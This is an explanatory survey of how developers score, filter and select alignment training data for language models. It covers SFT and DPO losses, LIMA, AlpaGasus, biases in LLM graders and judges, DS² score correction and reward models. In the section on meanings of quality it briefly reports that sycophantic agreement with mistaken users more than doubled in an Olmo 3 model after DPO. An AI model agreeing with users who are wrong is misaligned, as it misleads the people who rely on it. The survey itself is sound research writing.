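# Judging and Selecting Alignment Training Data for Language Models: Scoring, Filtering, Rewriting and Reweighting

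## What is alignment training data, and what makes an example good?

Alignment training data is the collection of instructions, answers and rankings that developers use to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 12 trillion for a family of open Japanese models. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably treat a question as something to answer. Post-training teaches it to respond as an assistant, using far less data than pretraining. That data can still include millions of items, too many for people to read, so developers look for ways to judge them automatically.

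### Examples and preference pairs

An example consists of one instruction together with one response. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made some of theirs from the how-to site wikiHow: the title of an article, "How to cook an omelette?", became the instruction, and the body of the article became the response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model on a set of such examples, so that it learns to reproduce the responses. Write x for the instruction, y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the response and P for the probability that the model gives to a token. SFT then minimises the following loss, averaged over all examples; the formula follows *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026):

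$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

In words, training makes each token of the response more probable, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The instruction usually adds nothing to the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), an open post-training recipe from Amazon, reports 44.5 billion tokens of SFT data, of which 27.0 billion contribute to the loss. The formula doesn't depend on whether a response is true or useful. SFT pushes the model toward whatever responses the set contains, which is why the choice of examples matters so much.

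A preference pair holds two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that could be used as a pair. The prompt asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life and requests three examples. One model answers with three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply. The other writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers the second response. A developer would mark that response as chosen and the repetitive one as rejected.

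Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it to replace a longer procedure, in which developers first fitted a reward model (a model that gives a response a numerical score) to human rankings and then ran reinforcement learning against its scores. DPO needs no separate reward model. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, it minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

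$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\bigr), \qquad g(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log P(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole response y. P_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The quantity g(y) measures how much more probable the response has become since DPO began. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in each update.

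DPO normally follows SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes pretraining, a shorter round of midtraining, SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 examples in an Olmo 3 SFT set and 259,922 pairs in an Olmo 3 preference set. Some recipes skip DPO. Rufus-Air, for example, goes directly from SFT on 9.01 million examples to seven stages of reinforcement learning.

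### The selection problem

Developers often have more candidate examples than they want to train on. The full collection is the pool, and the number they will select is the budget. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, set the problem out formally. Given a pool X of n examples and a budget m, find the subset S for which Q(S), the performance of the model after training on S, is highest:

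$$S^{*} = \underset{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = m}{\arg\max}\; Q(S)$$

Nobody can solve this problem directly. One of their pools held about 300,000 examples, and their budget was 6,000. The number of possible subsets has more than 12,000 digits. Computing each value of Q requires a training run and an evaluation, and the SFT run for Rufus-Air used 512 GPUs. The result is also noisy. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, and the scores spanned 7.7 points.

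So every method replaces Q with a score that is easier to compute. The score may be a grade from another language model, the output of a reward model, the trained model's loss on the response, or the length of the text. Developers usually then keep the m highest-scoring examples and drop the rest, though they can also rewrite the weak ones or give them less weight.

Using a score as a substitute requires two assumptions. The first is that the score tracks an example's effect in training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a response is under the pretrained model, on the theory that unlikely responses are more difficult and that difficult examples teach more. A model trained on the highest-perplexity examples scored 4.06 on a ten-point test, while one trained on a random selection of the same size scored 5.84. Most of the high-perplexity examples had very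 short responses.

The other assumption is that the value of a set is roughly the sum of the values of its examples. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares a method that scores each candidate independently with one that also favours diversity within the set. When each method selected 5% of the pool, their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differed by 0.9%. When each selected only 0.5%, about 1,350 examples, the independent scorer's result fell by 5.0% and the diversity-aware method's by 3.2%. Near-duplicates do more harm in a small set, where they take the place of examples that might have added something.

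### Four meanings of quality

Existing work indicates that quality matters more than quantity, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). This claim is hard to assess because researchers use "quality" to mean at least four different things.

A response can be good because it is correct, such as a sum with the right answer or a program that runs. This is easy to check when a reference answer exists. Kirouane and Petrocheilos discarded every generated chain of reasoning whose final answer didn't match the known one, and typically kept 60–95%, depending on the source. A response can also be good because people prefer it, which depends on tone, detail and layout as well as truth.

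An example can also be good for a particular model because that model cannot yet do the task but is close enough to learn it. The same example may be wasted on a stronger model, so its value depends on the model as well as the text. Chang and colleagues apply this idea during reinforcement learning by dropping prompts that the model already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves. Finally, a whole set of examples may be good because it covers the tasks the finished model will need to do, which no single example can.

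These meanings can conflict. In the Federal Reserve pair, the preferred answer wrongly warns that bond purchases may push up the interest on mortgages and car loans. Buying bonds raises their price and lowers interest rates. GPT-4 still called the answer accurate, and a model trained on the pair would learn the error along with the better layout. The problem can also affect a whole training stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with a user who is wrong, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after DPO.

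A correct example is also not always useful to the student model. A capable model learns almost nothing from a flawless answer to an easy question. Harder examples are not necessarily more useful, since an example may be hard for the model only because its answer is wrong.

### LIMA and the thousand-example claim

The idea that about 1,000 well-chosen examples are enough for alignment comes from LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment", Zhou et al.). LIMA proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

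They assembled 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied instructions but uniform responses, in the voice of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange they kept only answers that had at least 10 points, were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and weren't written in the first person. Then they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, with the plain SFT loss and no preference data.

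Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. These figures include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA model trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, which is a more informative comparison for data selection.

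To find the reason, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, using ChatGPT to grade its answers on a six-point scale. The model scored half a point higher when trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality than when trained on unfiltered ones. The filtered set also beat 2,000 examples from wikiHow, where the responses are just as polished but every instruction is a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues concede that the two sites differ in other ways too. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger brought no further improvement.

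Zhou and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses. Such examples take a lot of effort to write and are hard to produce at scale, and the model was less robust than commercial products. It answered only 6 of 10 malicious prompts safely. In 6 of 10 live conversations, it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 multi-turn dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent responses from 45.2% to 76.1%. They read this as support for their hypothesis because so few dialogues produced such a large improvement, but it illustrates poor coverage in the original thousand examples at least as well.

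A more serious limit was the test, which measured preference on chat-style prompts. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. On multi-step question answering, preference and accuracy agreed. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while accuracy kept rising with more examples.

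The hypothesis survives in a narrower form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge". They instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt large models to strong performance on some tasks. But reaching the best scores with a model that had only been pretrained typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training shortened these by several orders of magnitude. Post-training data therefore still contributes a good deal. Current practice fits this narrower version better than the original. Chang and colleagues, with their 9.01 million examples, describe SFT as a stage that builds capability and reject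 the view that it is a warm-up.

### Testing the trained model

Q stands for performance, which researchers measure in two ways whose results do not always agree. One is to give the model open-ended requests and have another language model, called an LLM judge, rate the answers. MT-Bench (Zheng et al.) has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The judge compares the model's answer to each instruction with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the score is the model's win rate.

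Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But model judges' errors tend to favor longer answers. When the researchers padded 23 answers by restating list items in other words, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Their corrected test estimates the win rate for answers of equal length, which narrows that range to 41.9–51.6%.

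This bias matters for data selection because models trained on long responses tend to write long answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. These models outperformed models trained on LIMA's hand-picked set, according to GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges. They suggest that long responses contain more to learn from, and they may be right, but a judge biased toward length could produce the same result.

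The alternative is a benchmark with fixed answers that a program can check, such as GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval for short programs or SQuAD for reading comprehension. Padding an answer does not raise its score on these benchmarks, but they miss other things. Zheng and colleagues point out that MMLU cannot effectively distinguish a chat assistant from its base model. Formatting can also distort scores. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models at first omitted the requested answer line on 70% of items, which almost entirely explained its low accuracy.

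A selection method can beat random selection on one kind of test and do worse than it on another. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a score that is high when the instruction gives the model little help in predicting the response. The trained model scored 45.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.4% for random selection, but 57.9 on SQuAD, compared with 83.5 for random selection.

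In both cases, the comparison is with a random baseline, which is a training set of the same size drawn at random from the same pool. Without one, matching the full pool with fewer examples proves little about the selection method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a structure score to select the best 15,607 of 62,562 Greek reasoning examples. Training on these gave a score of 69.5, the same as training on the whole pool, but 15,607 examples drawn at random gave 69.0, so selecting by structure gained only 0.5 points over random selection.

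One random draw is not enough either, because training runs vary so much. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) follows a common design, using 10,000 examples from each of three pools and reporting the mean of five seeds. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compares every method with five separate random draws. How the examples are drawn also matters. When Ivison and colleagues sampled equally from each source dataset instead of from the pool as a whole, their random baseline on AlpacaEval rose from 18.4% to 33.2%, and IFD's lead shrank by more than half.

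## Can a language model grade training examples, and does dropping the low grades help?

The most direct way to score an example is to ask a capable language model to grade it. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) graded a well-known dataset this way, dropped more than four fifths of it, and trained a better model on the rest than on the full dataset. The result made LLM grading a standard step in data preparation. On tests with fixed answers, however, selecting examples by grade is only slightly better than selecting them at random, and developers can only partly correct the errors in the grades.

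### AlpaGasus

Chen and colleagues started from the Alpaca dataset, whose 52,002 responses came from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003. Some of these responses are wrong, irrelevant or empty. To find the bad ones, the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, giving the score first and then an explanation. ChatGPT graded in half-point steps. After looking at a histogram of the scores, the researchers set the threshold at 4.5, which left 9,229 examples.

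They then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on those examples, using Alpaca's training script. For comparison, they trained the same models on the full set and on about 9,000 examples drawn at random. GPT-4 judged the answers to 730 instructions from four test sets, with each pair of answers shown in both orders because LLM judges tend to favour one position. The model trained on the filtered examples beat the full-data model on all four sets, and also beat the random baseline. Filtering cut the 7B model's training time from 80 minutes to 14.

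The threshold made a large difference. At 4.0 the filter kept 39,000 examples, and the resulting model was roughly as good as one trained on everything. Random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 examples from the 9,229 gave weaker models than the full 9,229 did, and it took about 6,000 to match a model trained on all of Alpaca. That suggests the benefit came from removing poor examples, not from having fewer examples.

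People agreed with GPT-4 on the comparison with the full data. Three participants compared the 13B models' answers to 160 prompts, and by majority vote the filtered model had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. The benchmarks with fixed answers are less flattering:

| Benchmark | 7B, random 9k | 7B, filtered 9k | 7B, full 52k | 13B, random 9k | 13B, filtered 9k | 13B, full 52k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
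| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.60 | 38.92 | 38.67 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 33.40 | 34.40 | 33.84 |
| HumanEval (code) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |

Filtering beat random selection in all eight comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.87 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the filtered models' lead over the random ones there is only one problem at each size. On MMLU, models trained on the full data scored highest at both sizes, by about two points. This may be because MMLU covers many subjects and a strict filter makes the training data less broad.

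Chen and colleagues found one such loss of breadth. The filter kept 85 of the 718 Alpaca examples that mention a common programming language, when its average rate would have kept about 127. The model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage in coding. They concluded that a filter should keep the categories in balance, though a grader cannot do this if it is given only one example at a time.

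The approach also worked with another grader and another dataset. When Claude-2 did the grading, GPT-4 judged a model trained on about 8,000 selected Alpaca examples to be better than one trained on 8,000 random ones. Applying the same threshold to Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, left 2,996 examples, and GPT-4 again preferred the answers from the model trained on the filtered set.

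### How graders err

In the graded examples that Chen and colleagues published, ChatGPT was rating accuracy but also marked correct answers down for not being fuller. A Dolly response that listed seven crops grown in California, when the instruction asked for at least seven, got 4.0 because the list could have been more comprehensive. A correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature also got 4.0, for lack of further information. Both scores fall below the threshold. An Alpaca response listing non-alcoholic drinks got 4.5 and stayed, even though it includes milkshakes twice. So a filter nominally about accuracy also pushes the training set toward fuller answers. The penalty seems to fall on open questions, since the short answer "Good luck", as the translation of "Bonne chance", got a 5.

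Graders also tend to give many examples the same score. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, had three models grade a pool of 300,000 examples on a final scale of 0 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave a large share of them a 3, while GPT-4o-mini spread its grades somewhat more. When tens of thousands of examples have the same grade, the grade cannot rank them, and the selection depends largely on how ties are broken. A finer scale helps a little. The models first graded from 1 to 10, and *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) gives the conversion: grades of 1 to 4 all become 0, 5 to 8 become 1 to 4, and 9 and 10 become 5. This keeps more of the distinctions in the upper half of the original scale, where most of the grades are.

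The choice of scale also affects the grade. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had five models score texts for three tasks, one of them toxicity, and varied only the format, range or sign of the scale. About 20% of the texts moved to a different category. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed most closely with people on a 0–5 scale, which is the scale used in the AlpaGasus prompt. Human raters were reliable on both open-ended quality and more objective judgements, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, but panels of models were much less reliable on open-ended quality. Grading a training response usually means judging open-ended quality.

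Rewording the prompt has a smaller effect, at least for text. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures how much a grader's scores vary across wordings, where 0 means no variation, and sets 0.10 as the acceptable limit. On three text datasets, the graders mostly stayed below 0.30, and several combinations of model and criterion met the 0.10 limit. A fixed threshold such as 4.5 is still fragile, because a small shift in the scores can move thousands of examples across it.

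Some grading errors occur because the model lacks the relevant information. In an example from Pang and colleagues, the question is where a gunshot injured Donald Trump in 2024, and the response denies that anyone shot him. The model graded the response 5, while a human graded it 1. A model whose training data ended before the shooting could not have caught the mistake.

### Correcting noisy scores

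Pang and colleagues treat these errors as noise with a pattern that one can estimate. Their method, DS², needs no human grades. Let y be the score an example deserves and ỹ the grade it received. A grader's errors then form a table of probabilities called the score transition matrix:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$$

A perfect grader would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The deserved scores are unknown, so DS² brings in an assumption. It converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and supposes that an example and its two nearest neighbours deserve the same score. Any disagreement among their three grades must then be grading error. If pᵢ is the share of examples that deserve score i, and errors on the three are independent, the probability of seeing the grades a, b and c together is

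$$P(a,b,c) = \sum_{i} p_i\, T_{ia}\, T_{ib}\, T_{ic}$$

The left-hand side is a frequency we can count in the pool. Counting it for every combination of grades gives enough equations to estimate T and p.

The matrix describes the grader as a whole, and the next step is to find the individual mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the share of examples with grade j that deserve some other score is

$$1 - \frac{T_{jj}\, p_j}{P(\tilde{y} = j)}$$

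If this comes to 20% for grade 5, DS² takes the 20% of grade-5 examples whose grades agree least with their neighbours' grades, and replaces those grades with the ones the neighbours suggest. A safeguard limits the number of changes, because otherwise neighbours with the very common grade of 3 would lower the grades of many good examples. Finally, DS² sorts the pool by corrected score and breaks ties in favour of examples that lie far from their neighbours, which adds diversity.

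Pang and colleagues selected 10,000 of the 300,000 examples, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks with fixed answers. Training on randomly selected examples gave a score of 57.4 over three draws, and training on the full pool gave 57.7.

| Grader | Highest grades only (AlpaGasus) | DS² without correction | DS² with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
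| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

Selecting the examples with the highest grades beat random selection by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Breaking ties by diversity added another 1.1 to 2.1, and correcting the scores added 0.4 to 1.2. The correction helped with every grader, though it was the smaller part of the improvement. It also made the choice of grader less important, reducing the average gap between the best and worst grader across five budgets from 1.60 points to 0.70. When Pang and colleagues applied the corrected scores to the plain AlpaGasus method with GPT-4o-mini as grader, the result rose from 58.1 to 59.5 with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, but only from 50.1 to 50.3 with Mistral-7B.

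The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. With GPT-4o-mini's grades, DS² scored 11.2 points above random selection on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 2.3 points below it on BBH.

The assumption that neighbours deserve similar scores is weakest when the score depends on correctness. Two answers to the same sum may differ by one digit and have nearly identical embeddings, while only one deserves a high score. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their grades also cover rarity and informativeness, and that a few violations have little effect when averaged over the whole pool. DS² can repair erratic grading much better than a consistent bias, because it requires errors to be independent. If a grader overrates a certain style, it will also overrate the neighbours written in that style, and their agreement will look like accuracy.

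### The thousand longest responses

The longest-response rule of Zhao and colleagues takes almost no compute to apply, so comparing it with grading tests whether the grader is needed. They compared the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses against LIMA and against the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had graded highest. The longest and highest-graded sets hardly overlapped. Most of the longest examples had a grade of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus threshold would have removed them.

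Even so, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 both preferred the answers of the model trained on the longest examples. That model won 72.1% of PaLM-2's comparisons against a model trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and lost 9.9%. On MT-Bench, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest examples scored 3.96, the one trained on random examples 3.74, and the one trained on the highest-graded examples 3.63.

Longer examples were not always better. In Evol-Instruct, a pool of more complex instructions, training on the highest-graded 1,000 examples gave a win rate of 4.32% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 4.09% for the longest 1,000. Mistral-7B also scored higher on MT-Bench when trained on the highest-graded Alpaca examples (6.06) than on the longest (5.80). LIMA's responses are on average more than twice as long as those in the longest-Alpaca set, but the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest-Alpaca set was still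 preferred.

To try to rule out length bias in the judges, Zhao and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B models to write answers of similar length. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples, though its answers averaged 184 tokens against 197 for the model trained on all of Alpaca. The researchers also collected 425 preferences from people told to ignore length, and the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest examples won 71.0% of comparisons against the one trained on all of Alpaca. This is fairly convincing evidence that training on the longest examples made answers better to read. On knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, however, models trained on the longest and the highest-graded examples scored about the same, each roughly one point above the pretrained model.

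This implies that a response's quality differs from its value as training material. A long response has more room for errors that lower its accuracy grade, however much it may teach a model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo favours length when it compares answers but other features when it grades a single example. So although the AlpaGasus grades are biased toward fuller answers, the longest answers don't necessarily get the highest grades. Selection by length is a second baseline for testing a new grader, besides random selection, and *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* found it a stable choice even with pools of more than a million examples.

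### When the grader and the judge share a preference

In AlpaGasus, one OpenAI model wrote the training responses, another (ChatGPT) graded them, and a third (GPT-4) judged the trained student's answers. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 both give higher scores to a certain tone and layout, ChatGPT's grades would select examples with those features and the student would learn them. GPT-4 would then score the student higher even if filtering had not made its answers more correct or useful.

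In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a closely related effect, a judge's bias toward student models trained on its own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Each of the three models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, they compared a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B students, the win rate under the teacher was 23.6% above that average. If the average were 50%, the student would win about 62% of the time under its teacher and about 38% under the other judge.

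For GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 the figure was −0.1%. The measure only detects disagreement between judges, so two judges with the same bias would also produce a figure near zero, and replacing one with the other would not reveal the bias. A grader only chooses among responses that something else wrote, so it probably influences the student's style less than a teacher does, but the experiment did not test a grader.

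In human studies, participants preferred the AlpaGasus model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 63 of the 96 cases that were not ties, and they preferred the longest-response model to the same baseline in 71.0% of such cases. The improvements are therefore noticeable to people, and not only found in evaluations by GPT-4. But neither study shows that people would notice a difference between a model trained on examples a grader chose and one trained on the same number drawn at random.

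Benchmarks with fixed answers measure the effect of filtering more directly, because their scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The gains over random selection given earlier, 0.15 to 1.87 points for Chen and colleagues and 0.7 to 1.3 for plain grading in the tests by Pang and colleagues, come from such benchmarks. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found that filtering with DeepSeek-V3 produced a better Llama-2-7B-Chat model than random filtering, with some fluctuation at middling sizes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues, however, found that direct grading did worse than random selection. These results suggest that plain grading adds about a point on such tests, and that shared preferences may account for part of the larger gains measured by LLM judges.

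Grades are an even less certain guide to whole datasets. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on each of 8 to 14 public datasets in six fields, and checked whether 17 existing measures of quality and diversity predicted the results. Several measures are small models that imitate an LLM's grades. The measures either worked in only a few fields or changed direction, so that a higher average score went with better results for some combinations of field and model and worse results for others.

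### Rubrics and current models

Recent graders are far stronger than ChatGPT was in 2023, and developers now usually give them a rubric, a written set of criteria to score separately. *OmniEdu* (2026), a report on open models for education, uses a typical one. GPT-5.6-Terra scores each problem-solving example from 1 to 5 on problem validity, answer correctness, reasoning correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. An example stays if every score is at least 3 and the critical ones, such as correctness, are at least 4. Separate scores avoid the problem in the seven crops example, where a single number mixed accuracy with completeness. A correct but brief answer can score as low as 3 for completeness and still pass.

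How well a model grades depends heavily on the rubric. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RubricWorld*, changed only the grader's scoring instructions, and gpt-5-mini's accuracy on one set of student essays rose from 18.20% to 46.70%. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that judges best separated good responses from bad ones when they used a rubric a person had written for the specific request. General rubrics helped less, and model-generated rubrics still fell short of human-written ones. Rubrics do not fix every weakness described above. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, scores were just as sensitive to the scoring scale with a rubric as without one.

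There is less evidence from trained models. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes a grader that scores educational value, logic, coherence, factual consistency and safety. The developers calibrated it against human annotations. Removing about half of the candidate examples raised the mean of six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83. BBH rose by 10.10 points, so the other five benchmarks must have lost a combined 3.8 points. The baseline was the full pool, and a random half might have produced some of the same gain.

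*MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, using trajectories, the full records of a coding agent's attempts to fix real software issues. The common filter keeps an attempt if the final code passes the tests. Passing is weak evidence that the steps were good, and the filter can't choose between attempts at the same issue when they all pass or all fail, as they did for 90.1% of issues in the pool. When one attempt passed and another failed, an LLM judge picked the failed one as more useful for training 28.3% of the time.

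In one method, a coding agent writes and repeatedly revises the filter, which consists of fixed rules, a rubric for an LLM grader and a formula for combining the two. After each round, an LLM judge compares pairs of trajectories, and the agent sees where the filter ranked a pair differently from the judge, along with the judge's reasons. The method keeps a revision only if it improves agreement with the judge on a separate set of pairs that the agent never sees. To reduce position bias, a verdict counts only if the judge reaches it with the pair in both orders. The finished filter then scores each trajectory on its own, which takes much less computation than comparing every pair. The search doesn't require training a model. A rival method that trains a model to test each candidate filter cost 3.5 times as much and tried 3 candidates instead of 45.

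Kim and colleagues selected 1,000 trajectories from each of two pools and fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on them. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which runs a project's own tests on the code the model writes. With the first pool of 4,286 trajectories, the model scored 64.0% when trained on the filtered set, 61.7% on a random selection and 63.1% on the full pool. With the second pool of 17,220, it scored 56.5% on the filtered set, 52.9% on a random selection and 54.0% on the full pool. The filtered set's 2.3-point lead over random selection in the first pool is not much larger than the reported uncertainty of 1.6 points in the random result. The 3.6-point lead in the second pool is stronger evidence, and it can't be explained by a preference shared by grader and judge, because the score depends only on whether the code passes the tests.

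## How do reward models score data, and what do several objectives add to one score?

An LLM grader writes its score as text, but a reward model outputs a number directly. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a score. They then train it on human or AI judgements of responses. A reward model can be small and doesn't generate text, so scoring millions of examples takes little compute. The meaning of the score depends on the kind of judgement used to train the model.

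### Scores learned from pairs

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, with y_w and y_l for the chosen and rejected responses. The Bradley–Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen response to

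$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)}\bigr)$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 73%, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. The loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with r in place of g.

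Only the difference between the two scores matters. If we add any constant c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, it cancels:

$$\bigl(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\bigr) - \bigl(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\bigr) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question at 4 and 2, and two answers to a legal question at 3 and 1. A threshold of 2.5 keeps the better answer to each question. A second reward model gives the same cooking scores but subtracts 2 from both legal scores, making them 1 and −1. It fits the preference pairs equally well, but the same threshold drops both legal answers.

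A trained model learns some offset for each prompt, and these offsets may be sensible, but the loss does not ensure this. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. A pairwise score can therefore support choosing between answers to the same prompt, but using one threshold across all the prompts in a pool needs separate evidence.

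Scores from different reward models are even harder to combine. *reward-lens* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of better and worse responses. The gap between the two responses' scores was typically 4 to 10 units for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, so a plain average of the models' scores would depend almost entirely on Skywork-Reward.

### Rating several attributes

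Training on absolute ratings is one way to get a common scale. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI had about 1,000 annotators rate 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Annotators' agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.465, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.706 after Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings of up to five, and removed unreliable annotators. Dropping the responses that annotators still disagreed on raised it to 0.791. Some of this rise follows automatically from discarding the ratings that differed most. The process removed about half of all ratings, and agreement on coherence and complexity was still only about 0.43.

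The reward model has five outputs, and training minimises the squared error between each output and the corresponding human rating. A 3 for correctness should therefore mean the same for every prompt, to the extent that annotators used the scale consistently. A model trained on pairs learns only from which answer won, so it may learn to reward length if longer answers win more often, whereas a model that predicts verbosity separately can distinguish it from helpfulness. The two correlate at only 0.06 in the HelpSteer2 ratings.

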